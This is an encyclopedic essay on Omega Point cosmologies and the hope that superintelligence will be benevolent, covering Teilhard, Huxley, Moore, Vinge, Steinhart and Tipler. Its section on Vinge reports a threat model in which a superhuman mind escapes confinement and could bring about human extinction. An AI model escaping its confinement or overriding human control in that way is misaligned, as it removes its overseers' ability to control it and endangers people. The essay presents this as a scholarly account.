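# Omega Point Cosmologies and the Expectation of a Benevolent Superintelligence

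## What it means to say the universe is heading toward a good mind

Cosmic teleology is the view that the universe as a whole develops toward an end or goal. Many religions contain some form of it, and a number of modern thinkers hold a version in which the universe develops toward mind. In their account, matter gave rise to life, life gave rise to thinking animals, and thinking animals will give rise to something that thinks better than they do. Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, expected this ascent to end in a final state of maximal mind, which he called the Omega Point. The American physicist Frank Tipler later borrowed the name for something quite different, a theory about computation in a collapsing universe.

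Since the 1980s several writers on computing have joined this picture to a forecast about machines. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than any human in nearly every field. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described how one might arise. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed every human at intellectual work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and so on. Good added that people would then need to invent nothing further, provided the machine was docile enough to tell them how to control it. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted Good in *Technological Singularity* (1993) and popularized the word "singularity" for the predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes the future impossible for us to foresee. A singularitarian is someone who expects the singularity and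 works to bring it about or to make it go well.

Put the cosmic picture and the forecast together and a comforting argument appears, in five steps:

1. Cosmic or biological history tends toward more complexity or intelligence (the direction claim).
2. Machines continue that tendency, and superintelligence is its next stage.
3. The later, more intelligent stages are also morally better (the goodness claim).
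4. The good outcome includes the people now alive, or humanity as a whole (the beneficiary claim).
5. People should therefore trust the process, or hasten it.

Hardly anyone has defended all five steps in this form, and several of the best-known authors claimed less than their readers attributed to them. The steps should be kept separate because a person can accept one and reject the next. A universe might produce ever more capable minds that cared about nobody's welfare, or wonderful minds but no surviving humans. The step to machines also needs its own defence, since whatever drove some animals toward larger brains may not act on devices that engineers design and sell. Trusting the process is also hard to reconcile with trying to hasten it. If a good ending is certain, hurrying only brings it sooner, and anyone who thinks the process needs help has admitted that it could fail.

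### Where a direction could come from

Authors who see a direction in history disagree about what produces it, so an objection that refutes one account may not refute another.

Some believe that evolution has a goal, and that this end state, or a being already present there, pulls everything earlier toward it. Teilhard thought this way. If the goal is a loving God, its goodness needs no separate argument. But everything then depends on the goal being real, and a trend in the fossil record is evidence only that a change took place, not that something in the future caused it.

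Others look to physical law, such as Tipler, who held that the laws of physics require life to survive and to go on computing without limit before a final collapse. Astronomers can test this claim by finding out whether the universe is of the kind the theory requires. But a law that guaranteed the existence of minds would not by itself show that they would be good, so anyone who relies on such a law needs a separate argument for that.

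Selection can also produce a direction, without a goal or a guarantee. If more intelligent competitors win somewhat more often than they lose, the most intelligent creatures will tend to become more intelligent over time. The American journalist Robert Wright relies heavily on this kind of reasoning. The tendency toward intelligence lasts only while the conditions for it hold, and selection favors whatever is good at persisting and multiplying. People already disagreed in the nineteenth century about whether success at this coincides with moral goodness.

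### Spencer, Bergson and Alexander

The English philosopher Herbert Spencer produced the most influential Victorian theory of universal progress. His essay *Progress* (1857), published two years before Darwin's *Origin of Species*, starts from embryology. German researchers had established that a seed or egg begins nearly uniform, then develops parts that differ from one another, which in turn develop parts of their own. Spencer proposed that all progress consists in this change from the homogeneous to the heterogeneous. He found it in a solar system condensing out of a cloud, in the cooling Earth with its crust and climates, and in the trades, languages and arts of growing societies. He argued that complexity compounds because every change produces several more. A railway, for example, alters prices, occupations and habits across a country.

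Spencer began his essay by complaining that people usually count a change as progress only if it adds to human happiness. He called this conception "a teleological one" and proposed to study the changes apart from human interests. Some fifty pages later, he concluded that progress is "not a thing within human control, but a beneficent necessity". The essay argues that progress is necessary, but it supports the claim that progress is beneficent only with passing examples, such as cheaper goods and trips to the sea. In later work, Spencer accepted that the process must come to complete rest as the Sun loses its heat, but he still maintained that evolution could end only in perfection and happiness.

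The French philosopher Henri Bergson accepted that life has a direction but denied that it has a destination. *Creative Evolution* (1907) describes life as a single impetus that divides when it meets matter, as a gust of wind divides at a street corner. Species fit together, so far as they do, because they share an origin, so harmony lies "rather behind us than before". Bergson argued that assigning life an end presupposes a finished model that needs only carrying out, and therefore a future that already exists in the present. He allowed that we can look back and describe life's path as if it had aimed at something, but he was explicit that such a description has no value as a forecast, which is what the step from biology to machines requires.

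Bergson did give humanity a special place, but with qualifications. In *The Meaning of Evolution*, a passage from later in the book, he called man the "end" of evolution only in the sense that human consciousness broke free of the automatism that had trapped it in other animals. He saw no plan in this, and thought people would be different in body and in morals had life met other accidents. He also thought that human consciousness had become mainly intellect and lost almost all of its intuition in breaking free, so that one could imagine a more complete humanity than ours.

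Samuel Alexander, an Australian-born philosopher who taught at Manchester, came closer to an Omega Point in *Space, Time, and Deity* (1920). He described reality as a series of levels, in which matter emerges from space-time, life from matter and mind from life. He called the level above mind deity, and thought the universe was still striving to produce it, so a finished God did not yet exist. He also thought that beings at the level of mind cannot know what deity will be like. Vinge later placed a similar limit on forecasts about superhuman intelligence.

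### Huxley: the cosmic process is no moral guide

In 1857 Spencer left open whether the fossils really show life becoming more complex, out of respect for an authority who thought the evidence insufficient. A later footnote identifies this authority as Thomas Henry Huxley, the biologist who became Darwin's best-known public defender, and adds that Huxley had since changed his mind. So when Huxley attacked evolutionary optimism in his 1893 Romanes Lecture, *Evolution and Ethics*, he was disputing the moral authority of life's advance, not whether it had happened.

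Huxley began by observing that suffering grows in quantity and intensity with each grade of animal organisation and is greatest in civilised people, whose imagination adds regret about the past and anxiety about the future. This is awkward for the goodness claim because it makes the growth of mind responsible for more misery as well as more joy. Huxley then argued that humans won their position through cunning, ferocity and grabbing whatever they could, traits that civilised societies treat as sins and crimes. He added that pleasure and pain are not distributed according to desert. Greek thinkers had answered that complaint with theodicies, which defend the justice of God, and Huxley suggested calling Indian doctrines of rebirth a "cosmodicy", a defence of the cosmos itself. He did not think either defence had worked.

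Huxley then turned to the writers who hoped to derive an ethics from evolution, and he found two errors. He thought they were probably on the right track about how moral feelings evolved, but immoral feelings evolved too. "The thief and the murderer follow nature just as much as the philanthropist," he said, so explaining how feelings evolved gives no reason to prefer the moral ones. The second error came from the phrase "survival of the fittest". "Fittest" sounds like "best", but what counts as fit depends on conditions. If the northern hemisphere cooled again, selection would work as before but in the opposite direction, and the fittest plants might be lichens, diatoms and the microscopic organisms that turn snow red.

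Huxley wanted to replace the cosmic process with what he called the ethical process, which restrains the struggle for existence and aims at "the fitting of as many as possible to survive". He concluded that moral progress comes from combating the cosmic process, not from imitating it or running away from it.

Readers quickly saw a difficulty, since humans are part of nature and Huxley himself likened their contest with it to a small world taking on a large one. Leslie Stephen, replying within months in *Ethics and the Struggle for Existence* (1893), feared that the small one "may get the worst of it". If the ethical process did not come from evolution, its origin also needed explaining. Huxley conceded in a note that, strictly speaking, the ethical process is part of the cosmic process, just as the governor that limits a steam engine's speed is part of the engine. This concession gives some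 support to optimism, because it means evolution produced conscience at least once. It does not show that every more capable successor will have a similar restraint. According to the later orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so intelligence alone would not supply that restraint.

Huxley saw no limit to how far organised intelligence might improve the conditions of life, for a period longer than recorded history, and he pointed out that people had already bred sheepdogs from relatives of the wolf. But he rejected any expectation of a millennium. He thought that conditions on Earth would some day peak and then decline. Even a daring imagination, in his view, would hardly suggest that human intelligence could stop the decline, but about a century later Tipler suggested something very similar.

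### Moore: "more evolved" does not mean "better"

Ten years after Huxley's lecture, the Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore argued that goodness is a simple property that nobody can analyse in non-moral terms, and he called attempts to do so the "naturalistic fallacy". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he found the fallacy in hedonists such as Jeremy Bentham as well as in evolutionary ethicists. Moore's *Naturalistic Ethics* (1903), a chapter of *Principia Ethica*, takes Spencer as its main example.

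Spencer argued that co-operative, peaceful conduct is more evolved than warlike conduct, and claimed to have shown that it thereby gains "ethical sanction". Moore objected that Spencer needed a separate argument to show that later or more developed conduct is better. Darwin's theory does not provide one, because it explains equally well how a species we consider far lower might outlive us. Moore illustrated the danger with the Victorian habit of regarding Europeans as a "higher" race because they were displacing Native Americans. He remarked that the only evidence for this was that "we can kill them more easily than they can kill us."

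Moore acknowledged that in other passages Spencer said more evolved conduct is better only if life brings more pleasure than pain, which makes pleasure the standard and evolution at most a sign of it. But he replied that even a hedonist cannot assume that more life is better, because a little life, lived intensely, might hold more pleasure than a vast amount that was barely worth having. The same objection applies to forecasts of a universe filled with minds, since the number of minds does not determine how good their lives are.

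Moore allowed evolution three modest uses in ethics. A person may believe that later forms of life are better, but that is a separate ethical judgement, and it does not imply that every change was an improvement. A person may treat being more evolved as a sign of being better, but only after working out what is better and showing that the two go together. Evolutionary theory may also help people see which goals they can reach and how. Moore ruled out treating the mere fact that evolution runs in a certain direction as a reason for people to go that way.

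Moore also questioned whether evolution must lead upward. Natural selection is a law in the sense that certain conditions always produce certain results. Evolution from lower to higher is only something that happened during a certain period because the conditions were right. Under other conditions, the same laws would produce decline or the extinction of humanity. Moore thought people confused natural selection with this upward evolution and so treated a "temporary accident" as a law of nature.

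Moore's objection does not depend on his theory of goodness. Someone who thinks "good" means "pleasant" still has to show that more evolved creatures have pleasanter lives, and someone who thinks it means "just" has to show that they are more just. The same applies to "more intelligent", which replaced "more evolved" in twentieth-century versions of the argument. The objection leaves open whether superior minds will be good, but it shows that an author who says they will be must give a separate reason. The theories of Teilhard, Tipler and their successors differ a good deal in whether they give one.

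### Vinge's singularity without a promise

The paper that made the singularity famous gives no reason to expect a superintelligence to be good. Vinge presented it at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, and said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He accepted that technology has a direction and attributed it to competition. Each advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. This competition selects among firms and states, and nothing in it favours kind machines over unkind ones.

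Vinge expected competition to work against safety. He thought any rules strict enough to restrain a superhuman mind would leave it clearly less able than an unrestrained one, so rivals would prefer the dangerous version. He also thought confinement would fail, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would find a way out. He wrote that the aftermath could be "pretty bad", and named the physical extinction of the human race as one possibility, though perhaps not the most frightening. Humans have found many uses for animals, and he thought a posthuman world might have uses for human-level minds, some of them as components in larger systems.

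Vinge wrote that people still set the initial conditions, even if nobody can be sure which conditions are the right ones to set. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would prove clearly safer than building machines from scratch, but he could not show it, since evolution has left humans with deadly habits of competition that a newly built mind might lack. In the best outcome he could describe, humans became their own successors and treated those who stayed behind kindly. Even then, he was unsure who would benefit. He thought a mind that lives forever must keep growing, and he wondered what fellow-feeling it could have for the person it used to be once it had grown great enough.

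## Teilhard de Chardin: evolution rising toward Omega

In *The Phenomenon of Man*, Teilhard de Chardin (1955) argued that evolution could complete itself only through love, so whatever stood at its end had to be loving. He thus offered a reason to expect a superhuman mind to be kind, which Vinge did not do when he wrote almost four decades later.

Teilhard entered the Jesuit order at eighteen, carried stretchers in the First World War and trained in Paris as a palaeontologist. In the 1920s his superiors objected to his lectures on original sin and evolution and barred him from teaching. He returned to China, where he had already done fieldwork, spent most of the next twenty years there, and took part in the excavations that produced the fossils known as Peking Man. He wrote *The Phenomenon of Man* there in the late 1930s. The Church never gave him permission to publish it, but he needed permission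 only while he was alive, so he left his manuscripts to a friend. The French edition came out in 1955, the year he died.

In the preface to *The Phenomenon of Man*, Teilhard asked people to read the book "purely and simply as a scientific treatise". He said he was describing the order in which things had appeared, not explaining what caused them. Some of the book fits that description, but the parts that promise a good ending do not.

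### An inner side to matter

Teilhard's argument begins with human consciousness, which everybody knows from the inside. Physicists and chemists had got on well without it, and many scientists treated it as an oddity confined to the higher animals. Physicists had treated radium's radiation as a clue to matter in general, not as a quirk of one abnormal substance, and Teilhard thought the same method should apply to the mind. He reasoned that if nature is one system, something that shows plainly in humans must exist faintly everywhere, and concluded that all matter has a "within" as well as the outer side that scientists measure. Philosophers call this kind of view panpsychism. Teilhard used "consciousness" broadly, for anything from the dimmest inner perception to human thought.

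The comparison with radium supports less than Teilhard needed. Radium did lead physicists to facts about atomic nuclei in general, but most ordinary nuclei are stable, and an atom of common carbon is not even slightly radioactive. Similarly, the laws that produce consciousness in a brain could hold throughout nature without giving a stone any inner life. Some philosophers still defend panpsychism on other grounds, but fossils are not evidence for or against it.

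Teilhard also wanted to explain what drives matter toward greater complexity. Thought depends on physical energy, since "to think, we must eat", but the same slice of bread can feed very different thoughts, and he saw no hope of finding a fixed conversion rate between physical energy and thought. He therefore supposed that all energy is fundamentally psychic and has two components. Tangential energy, the kind physicists know, links a particle to others of the same complexity. Radial energy draws the particle toward greater complexity. When particles combine into a better arrangement, their radial energy rises, which makes a further arrangement possible, and so on.

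He saw that this would make the total energy of the universe grow, violating conservation of energy. He answered that the increase becomes noticeable only in beings as complex as humans. But around 1900 the American chemist Wilbur Atwater had shut volunteers in a calorimeter and found that the energy they gave off matched the energy in their food, with no sign of the extra radial energy. Teilhard did accept that usable physical energy eventually runs out, as the second law of thermodynamics requires. The material universe therefore dies in his account too, and anything evolution achieves has to survive outside it.

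### The law of complexity-consciousness

In *The Future of Man*, a collection of his essays, Teilhard defined a more complex thing as one that has more elements and whose elements are more tightly organised among themselves (quoted in Steinhart, 2008, *Teilhard de Chardin and Transhumanism*). The number and variety of the links between the elements count at least as much as the number and variety of the elements. A heap of sand therefore has low complexity however many grains it contains, because almost nothing ties one grain to another, while a living cell has high complexity.

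According to Teilhard's law, consciousness and complexity always rise together. Early matter consists of vast numbers of simple units whose inner sides are so faint that only their average behaviour shows, which is why physicists can describe it with statistical laws. Later matter includes living things, which are fewer and far more complex, and their spontaneity begins to show.

Among animals with brains, there is fair evidence for Teilhard's law that consciousness increases with complexity. Fossil skulls show that brains grew larger in several lines of mammals, especially the one that led to humans, and animals with more elaborate brains generally behave more flexibly. For things without nervous systems, there is no evidence for the law, since nobody can compare the inner life of a molecule with that of an atom.

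Teilhard's wording introduces the claim about goodness when he describes "spiritual perfection" and material complexity as two aspects of the same phenomenon. He explained "spiritual perfection" as how far a consciousness is gathered around a centre. This describes integration, and a well-integrated mind can be cruel. Moore had asked Spencer for a separate argument that more evolved conduct is better. The law of complexity-consciousness does not contain such an argument, but Teilhard offers one later, when he discusses love.

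### Life, reflection and the noosphere

Teilhard thought that gradual growth produces abrupt changes at certain points, as steady heating brings water to the boil. One such threshold was the origin of the living cell. Another was reflection, the ability of humans not just to know things, as animals do, but to know that they know them. He believed that our ancestors crossed this threshold in a single stride even though their bodies hardly changed. Fossils can show how little the bodies changed, but not that self-awareness appeared in a single stride, because it doesn't fossilize. In human children, it seems to develop gradually.

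As people spread over the planet, so did reflection, forming what Teilhard called the noosphere, a layer of connected thought around the Earth, on top of the layer of living things. He coined the word in 1925, and Robert Wright later used it in an argument about cooperation. In an introduction to the English edition, the biologist Julian Huxley explained how human history departs from the usual pattern of evolution. A successful group of animals normally splits into many species, and he put the number for birds at about 8,500. Humans remained one species because migrants kept meeting and having children together, and improved communications later drew their cultures together as well. Teilhard attached great importance to "the banal fact of the earth's roundness", because people and ideas that could spread out thinly for ever on an endless plain run into one another on a sphere, making thought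 denser and better organised.

This part of the theory does not require matter to have an inner side, and its account of the past holds up well. Humans are a single interbreeding species, and they are much more closely connected than they were in the 1930s. The forecast is less convincing, because contact can lead people to quarrel as well as to agree, and a dense network spreads propaganda as easily as science.

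Teilhard included machines in the noosphere. Steinhart collects passages in which he welcomed computers and the "young science of cybernetics" and described a nervous system covering the globe, which some commentators take as a forecast of the internet. Steinhart also calls him almost surely the first person to discuss technological progress accelerating to a singularity. But the superior mind in *The Phenomenon of Man* is humanity thinking together, with machines as its nerves. Teilhard's reasons for confidence would need further argument to apply to a machine that had its own goals and did not need people.

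### Why Omega has to be loving

Teilhard held that evolution had risen from atoms to cells and from cells to thinking animals, and he expected minds to unite next. He was pleased to find that the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had speculated along similar lines in 1932. Haldane wrote that if the cooperation of brain cells can produce our consciousness, the cooperation of humanity might produce what the philosopher Auguste Comte had called a "Great Being". Teilhard named the final state Omega, after the last letter of the Greek alphabet.

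Such a union might be horrible. Teilhard was writing while Hitler and Stalin ruled, and he conceded that the mass movements around him had produced an ant-hill instead of the brotherhood he had hoped for. He answered that "union differentiates". Cells that join into a body become more specialised, and he thought that people who join in the right way likewise become more fully themselves. The comparison is less reassuring than he suggested, because a body kills enormous numbers of its own cells for the good of the whole. Being different from one's neighbours is therefore no protection, and people would gain only from a special kind of union.

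Teilhard defined love as the affinity of one being for another and traced it down to the attraction between atoms. In his 1961 review of Teilhard's *The Phenomenon of Man*, published under the same title, Medawar identifies the assumption behind this, that nothing can appear late in evolution that did not exist in some dim form before. Teilhard thought force and common interests could align people from outside, but only love could join them at the centre of what they are and leave each of them intact. He argued that people cannot love a crowd or an abstraction, so there must be someone at the centre whom they can all love. Nor, he thought, can they give themselves to a being that does not exist yet. He concluded that Omega must be personal, already present, and more than the sum of the minds that reach it.

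He also argued for the same conclusion from the fear of death. Before humans appeared, evolution went on without anyone's consent. Reflective beings can ask what their efforts are for, and Teilhard predicted that they would go on strike if they became convinced that everything they achieved would perish. Evolution would then stop, because it now works through them. He could not believe that the universe had spent hundreds of millions of years producing thought only to stifle it. He concluded that something must preserve what evolution gains, and he held that Omega does this by receiving each person's consciousness at death.

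Needing a hope in order to keep working is not evidence that the hope is true. Even the need is doubtful, since many people who expect no afterlife and know that the Sun will burn out still raise children and plant trees. The argument persuades only someone who already trusts that what the universe produces will not be wasted, which is a religious conviction or something close to one. Teilhard openly acknowledged this in the epilogue, where he connected Omega with Christ and said he would probably never have proposed the hypothesis if he had not already found it alive in his own faith.

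In Teilhard's theory, Omega is good because it is a loving God, and human beings share in that goodness to the extent that they love. Intelligence does not produce goodness, so without God, the theory gives no reason to expect evolution to lead to a benevolent end.

### Evil may grow alongside good

Although Teilhard placed God at the end of evolution, he did not promise that everyone would reach that end. In the last chapter before the epilogue, he described two possible endings. In one, science conquers disease and hunger, hatred fades as people draw closer to Omega, and the final convergence takes place in peace. He said this outcome fitted his theory best and that people should work toward it as an ideal.

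Teilhard then allowed that evil might keep growing alongside good and reach its own height at the end, in some new form. Humanity would divide over whether to accept Omega, and love would carry only part of the noosphere to it, while the rest stayed behind on an exhausted planet. He remarked that this version was closer to the traditional Christian picture of the last days. Here he wrote "There are no summits without abysses", one of the lines Medawar put at the head of his review as examples of empty profundity. The line does sound empty out of context, but Teilhard was warning that greater powers make greater evils possible, so no one can fairly quote him in support of the claim that progress is safe.

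He also added an appendix on evil, because he expected readers to find the book too cheerful. In it he treated failure, decay, loneliness and the pains of growth as unavoidable by-products of evolution, which advances by trial and error. At the end he asked whether the world might contain more evil than evolution could explain, and left the answer to theologians.

### The biologists' objections

The British biologist Peter Medawar reviewed the book the year after he won a Nobel Prize. He called most of it nonsense, and said Teilhard could be excused of dishonesty only because he had taken such pains to deceive himself before deceiving others. Medawar spent much of the review ridiculing Teilhard's style, but he also raised several real objections.

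Medawar complained that Teilhard used "energy", "tension" and "force" as metaphors while relying on the authority these words have in physics. He also complained that *The Phenomenon of Man* treats consciousness as a form of energy, a dimension, something with mass and a swarm of particles. He pointed out that complexity cannot increase "in geometrical progression", as Teilhard said it did, unless it can be measured.

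The most damaging objection to Teilhard's claim that evolution has a direction concerns his use of nervous systems as evidence. He took their growth as proof that evolution has a main axis with humans at the top, but he set plants aside because they have no nervous systems, and he was evasive about insects. Medawar summed this up as a law that holds in every line of evolution except those in which it does not hold. Anyone can find an axis by looking back from a chosen endpoint, and someone tracing the history of photosynthesis could put trees at the top. The evidence does support a weaker claim, that the most elaborate brains on Earth have become more elaborate over time. But most organisms have remained simple, and an increase at the upper end of the range is not evidence that the universe is striving toward mind.

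Medawar allowed for some tendency toward complexity in evolution. He thought genes might by nature produce solutions more elaborate than necessary, and he suggested that Teilhard's radial energy, put soberly, was the information in an organism's genetic instructions. He objected to calling this information consciousness. He was less fair to Teilhard's argument about love, because he simply laughed at the idea that persons could survive intact inside Omega.

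George Gaylord Simpson, an American palaeontologist who knew Teilhard and respected his technical work, reviewed the book in *Scientific American* in 1960. Teilhard had defended the old term "orthogenesis" for the idea that lineages evolve in a set direction. Simpson had spent much of his career using fossils, including the famous horse series, to show that lineages branch and that trends begin, stop and sometimes reverse. He also thought Teilhard was a mystic first and a scientist second, whose religious conclusions were really his premises, and Teilhard's epilogue largely supports this view.

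### Julian Huxley and "transhumanism"

Julian Huxley's grandfather, T. H. Huxley, had told the Victorians to combat the cosmic process. In his own Romanes Lecture in 1943, Julian tried to connect moral codes with the general trends of evolution. He met Teilhard in Paris three years later and felt that they had been following parallel roads since their twenties. In his introduction to *The Phenomenon of Man*, he welcomed the noosphere, the idea of convergence and the treatment of evolution as one process running from matter to culture. Teilhard had been delighted by Huxley's remark that evolution was at last becoming conscious of itself in modern scientific man.

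Huxley could not follow Teilhard "all the way" in reconciling Christianity with evolution, and he thought Teilhard was not careful enough about treating impersonal things as persons. He suspected that Omega was only the furthest stage people can now imagine. He also expected biologists to find too little in the book about natural selection, and theologians to find its treatment of sin and suffering inadequate. He took from it the message that humanity has an immense future "on condition that we increase our knowledge and our love". Huxley thus made love a condition that people have to meet by themselves and might fail to meet, whereas in Teilhard's system a loving God already draws them onward.

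Huxley expressed the same outlook in "Transhumanism", a short essay published in 1957. He wrote that the human species could, if it wished, transcend itself as a whole, and he proposed "transhumanism" as a name for that belief. Humans would remain human while realising new possibilities of their nature, and they would have to identify those possibilities through deliberate study. He did not posit an Omega Point in the essay or claim that humanity was certain to succeed.

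The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought Teilhard had made this kind of partial agreement too easy. In a 1960 review, partly reprinted in the Club Troppo blog post *Michael Polanyi in 1960 on Teilhard de Chardin on evolution* (2023), he complained that people with opposite views could read the text with equal enthusiasm. He took this as a sign that Teilhard had avoided many of the decisive issues. An unbelieving biologist and a devout Catholic could both admire the book because each could read a different reason for hope into it.

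### Steinhart's exchange of consciousness for computing power

The American philosopher Eric Steinhart set out to make Teilhard usable for secular transhumanists. He argued that many of them already worked within Teilhard's framework without knowing where it came from. He considered panpsychism obsolete and thought Teilhard was wrong to attribute consciousness to polymers and cells, so he replaced consciousness with computation.

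Steinhart began by defining complexity more strictly, using the physicist Charles Bennett's concept of logical depth. An object's logical depth is the time a computer would need to generate it from a program that is nearly as short as possible. A string of a million zeros is shallow because a short program can generate it quickly. A record of a million coin tosses is also shallow, since the shortest program for it contains the whole record and just prints it. A table of the planets' positions over many centuries is deeper because a short program can produce it only through a long calculation.

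This partly answers Medawar's complaint that complexity has no measure, although there is no general way to calculate an object's exact depth. It also improves on his suggestion of information content, which by the usual measures is highest for the coin tosses. Steinhart inferred that more complex objects should appear later in any evolutionary process. Deep objects do take a long time to produce, so they cannot appear early, but the definition allows that they may never appear, as on a planet that stays sterile.

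Steinhart defined computer X as more powerful than computer Y if X can simulate Y but Y cannot simulate X. In his version of the law, increasingly complex systems emerge together with increasingly powerful computers. In his account, atoms do not compute. Computation begins with networks of polymers that regulate one another's production and continues through cells and brains to technology.

The definition cannot rank machines near the top of the scale. Computer scientists call a machine universal if it can simulate any other computer, given enough time and memory. Two universal machines can each simulate the other, so neither counts as more powerful. The only way to rank them is by how much memory or speed they actually have, and that ranking has little to do with wisdom.

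Teilhard's claim that evolution leads to something good loses its support when Steinhart's law replaces his. Teilhard's law was about inner life, so someone who values rich experience could see its growth as a gain. Steinhart's scale ranks things by their ability to simulate other machines, which need not involve any experience, so a universe could rise on it forever without containing anyone who enjoys anything. The new law also leaves out love. A computer that could simulate a person in detail might use the simulation to comfort or manipulate them, and its power would be the same in both cases.

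Steinhart admired Teilhard's belief that the kingdom of heaven is open to everyone, not just to a racial or economic elite. This is a form of the beneficiary claim. Teilhard drew it from Christianity, so a secular reader who wants to keep it has to defend it on other grounds. Not all of Teilhard's plans for improving humanity were as generous. Huxley mentions in a footnote that Teilhard envisaged a eugenics section in a proposed institute for human studies.

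### The Catholic Church, from warning to citation

In June 1962 the Holy Office, the Vatican department responsible for doctrine, issued a formal warning about Teilhard's works. It said they contained ambiguities, and even serious errors, that offended Catholic doctrine, but it did not list the errors. It told bishops and the heads of seminaries and universities to protect people's minds, especially those of the young.

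The Vatican's tone later softened. In 1981 its Secretary of State sent a warm letter for the centenary of Teilhard's birth, but when newspapers reported a rehabilitation, the Holy See replied that the warning still stood. Joseph Ratzinger had drawn on Teilhard in *Introduction to Christianity* (1968), and as Pope Benedict XVI he praised Teilhard's vision of the cosmos as a living offering to God. Pope Francis cited him in a note to *Laudato si'* (2015), an encyclical on the environment. Members of the Pontifical Council for Culture petitioned Francis in 2017 to lift the warning, but he never formally did. Both popes adopted Teilhard's picture of a universe gathered into Christ, but not his concept of radial energy.

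The Vatican's recent documents on technology are much more skeptical of the idea that humanity can engineer its own ascent. The International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026) describes transhumanism as naively uncritical of scientific and technological progress, and calls its quest for immortality within this world naive and arrogant. The commission holds that human fulfilment is a gift from God. Teilhard would have agreed on that point, at least, since his Omega exists before anyone reaches it.

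*Magnifica Humanitas* (Leo XIV, 2026), an encyclical on safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence, opens with a choice between a new Tower of Babel and a city built for the common good. Leo examines transhumanism and posthumanism as narratives that underlie the promises of AI, and contrasts them with grace, which he presents as the authentic "more than human".

Ilia Delio, a Franciscan sister and theologian, compared the encyclical with Teilhard in the National Catholic Reporter in June 2026, treating him as an alternative to it rather than a source. She traced Leo's argument to the doctrine that humans bear the image of God, the theology of the Trinity and a Thomistic idea of a God who acts on people from beyond. She was most troubled by the word "remain" in Leo's statement that our duty is "to remain profoundly human". She thought it implied that human nature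 is already complete and needs only guarding, whereas Teilhard asked what humans are becoming.

Delio wrote that Teilhard knew the convergence that could produce the noosphere could also produce totalitarianism. He and Leo agree about this danger but differ on the remedy. Leo looks to governance and protection, while Teilhard looked to a deeper inner life, which technology can serve but cannot replace. Without love at the centre, Teilhard expected greater complexity to end in domination.

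## Tipler's physics: endless computation before a final collapse

Teilhard accepted that the material universe would run down, so he placed whatever survives outside it. Tipler, a mathematical physicist at Tulane University in New Orleans, argued that minds would stay inside the universe and never run out of time, even though the universe lasts only a finite number of years. He started from a question that the physicist Freeman Dyson had raised at the end of the 1970s.

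### Dyson's question

Dyson (1979) argued in *Time without end* that life need not freeze in a universe that expands for ever. Most physicists who thought about the distant future expected life either to freeze in such a universe or to burn in one that collapsed. Dyson assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material. Life could then move into colder and colder bodies, perhaps clouds of charged dust grains that communicate by electromagnetic signals. He also assumed that a creature rebuilt to run at half the temperature would have the same thoughts at half the speed. It would use a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy.

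Life could not keep cooling for ever while thinking continuously. Each time its temperature halves, the most heat it can radiate falls to an eighth, which is a faster drop than in the heat it produces. Below a certain temperature, it could not get rid of its waste heat. Dyson's solution was for life to hibernate, thinking in bursts and continuing to radiate heat while it slept. He found a schedule of cooling and sleeping on which the number of thoughts grows without limit while the total energy used stays finite. By his estimate, a society as complex as present-day humanity could live for ever on about as much energy as the Sun radiates in eight hours.

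Collapsing universes gave Dyson claustrophobia, and he spent less time on them. As such a universe shrinks, its background radiation heats up, and life could run hotter and faster to match. He calculated that creatures that kept pace with the background would use infinite energy but have only a finite number of thoughts. He concluded that biological clocks "can never speed up fast enough" to fit endless experience into a finite universe. Tipler told Horgan (2024), in *Is the Omega Point Ironic Science?*, that Dyson's paper had inspired his theory. Tipler had wondered whether life could last for ever in a collapsing universe after all.

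In 1986 Tipler and the British cosmologist John Barrow published *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle*. According to the usual anthropic principle, observers can find themselves only in places where observers can live. Barrow and Tipler added a "final" anthropic principle, according to which intelligent information processing must arise in the universe and, once it has arisen, will never die out. The usual principle doesn't support this one, since observers can exist now in a universe that will later become uninhabitable. Martin Gardner, an American writer on mathematics and pseudoscience, reviewed the book in the *New York Review of Books* and proposed renaming the final principle the "completely ridiculous anthropic principle", or CRAP.

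### Three conditions for life to last for ever

Tipler (1989), in *The Omega Point as Eschaton*, a paper for the religion and science journal *Zygon*, defined life as anything that codes information which natural selection preserves. Tipler (1994), in *The Physics of Immortality*, accepted that this makes cars alive, since they reproduce in factories with human help and compete for buyers. He regarded a mind as a computer program, and a person as a program that can pass the Turing test by conversing as a human would. Someone who thinks a mind is more than information processing will not count endless computation as endless life, whatever the physics allows. Given his definitions, Tipler held that life lasts for ever if three conditions hold:

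1. Information processing continues along at least one history all the way to the end of time.
2. The total amount processed is infinite, counting only results that could reach that history.
3. The amount of information in storage grows without limit as the end approaches.

In the second condition, Tipler measures time by thoughts instead of clocks. He considers a person who has thought ten times as much as another to have lived, in a fundamental sense, ten times as long.

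He added the third condition to rule out repetition. A computer with three bits of memory has only eight possible states, so if it follows fixed rules, it must return to an earlier state by its eighth step and loop from then on. A larger memory only makes the loop longer. Tipler thought such an eternity would be morally repugnant. The philosopher John Leslie disagreed in his review of the 1994 book for the London Review of Books, arguing that a repeated pleasure is no worse if the person enjoying it cannot tell that it has occurred before. Dyson also wanted an ever-growing memory, and had suggested storing records in quantities such as the angle between two stars, which later civilisations could measure ever more precisely.

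### Infinite thought in finite time

Storing a bit of information irreversibly requires a minimum amount of energy proportional to the temperature. A computer's maximum speed is therefore proportional to P/T, its power divided by its temperature. The most it can process before the end of time is proportional to the integral of P/T, which is the sum of P/T over all the time that remains. Tipler's second condition requires this integral to be infinite.

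Suppose one hour remains before the final collapse, and a computer has enough power to process 1,000 bits an hour. If P/T stays constant, it processes 500 bits in the first half hour, 250 in the next quarter hour, 125 in the next eighth, and so on, for a total of 1,000. If P/T instead grows in inverse proportion to the time remaining, the computer's speed doubles whenever the remaining time halves. It then processes about 693 bits in the first half hour and another 693 each time the remaining time halves again. There are infinitely many halvings before the collapse, so the total has no limit, even though less than an hour passes by the clock.

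| Bits processed | P/T constant | P/T grows as 1/(time remaining)^⅔ | P/T grows as 1/(time remaining) |
|---|---|---|---|
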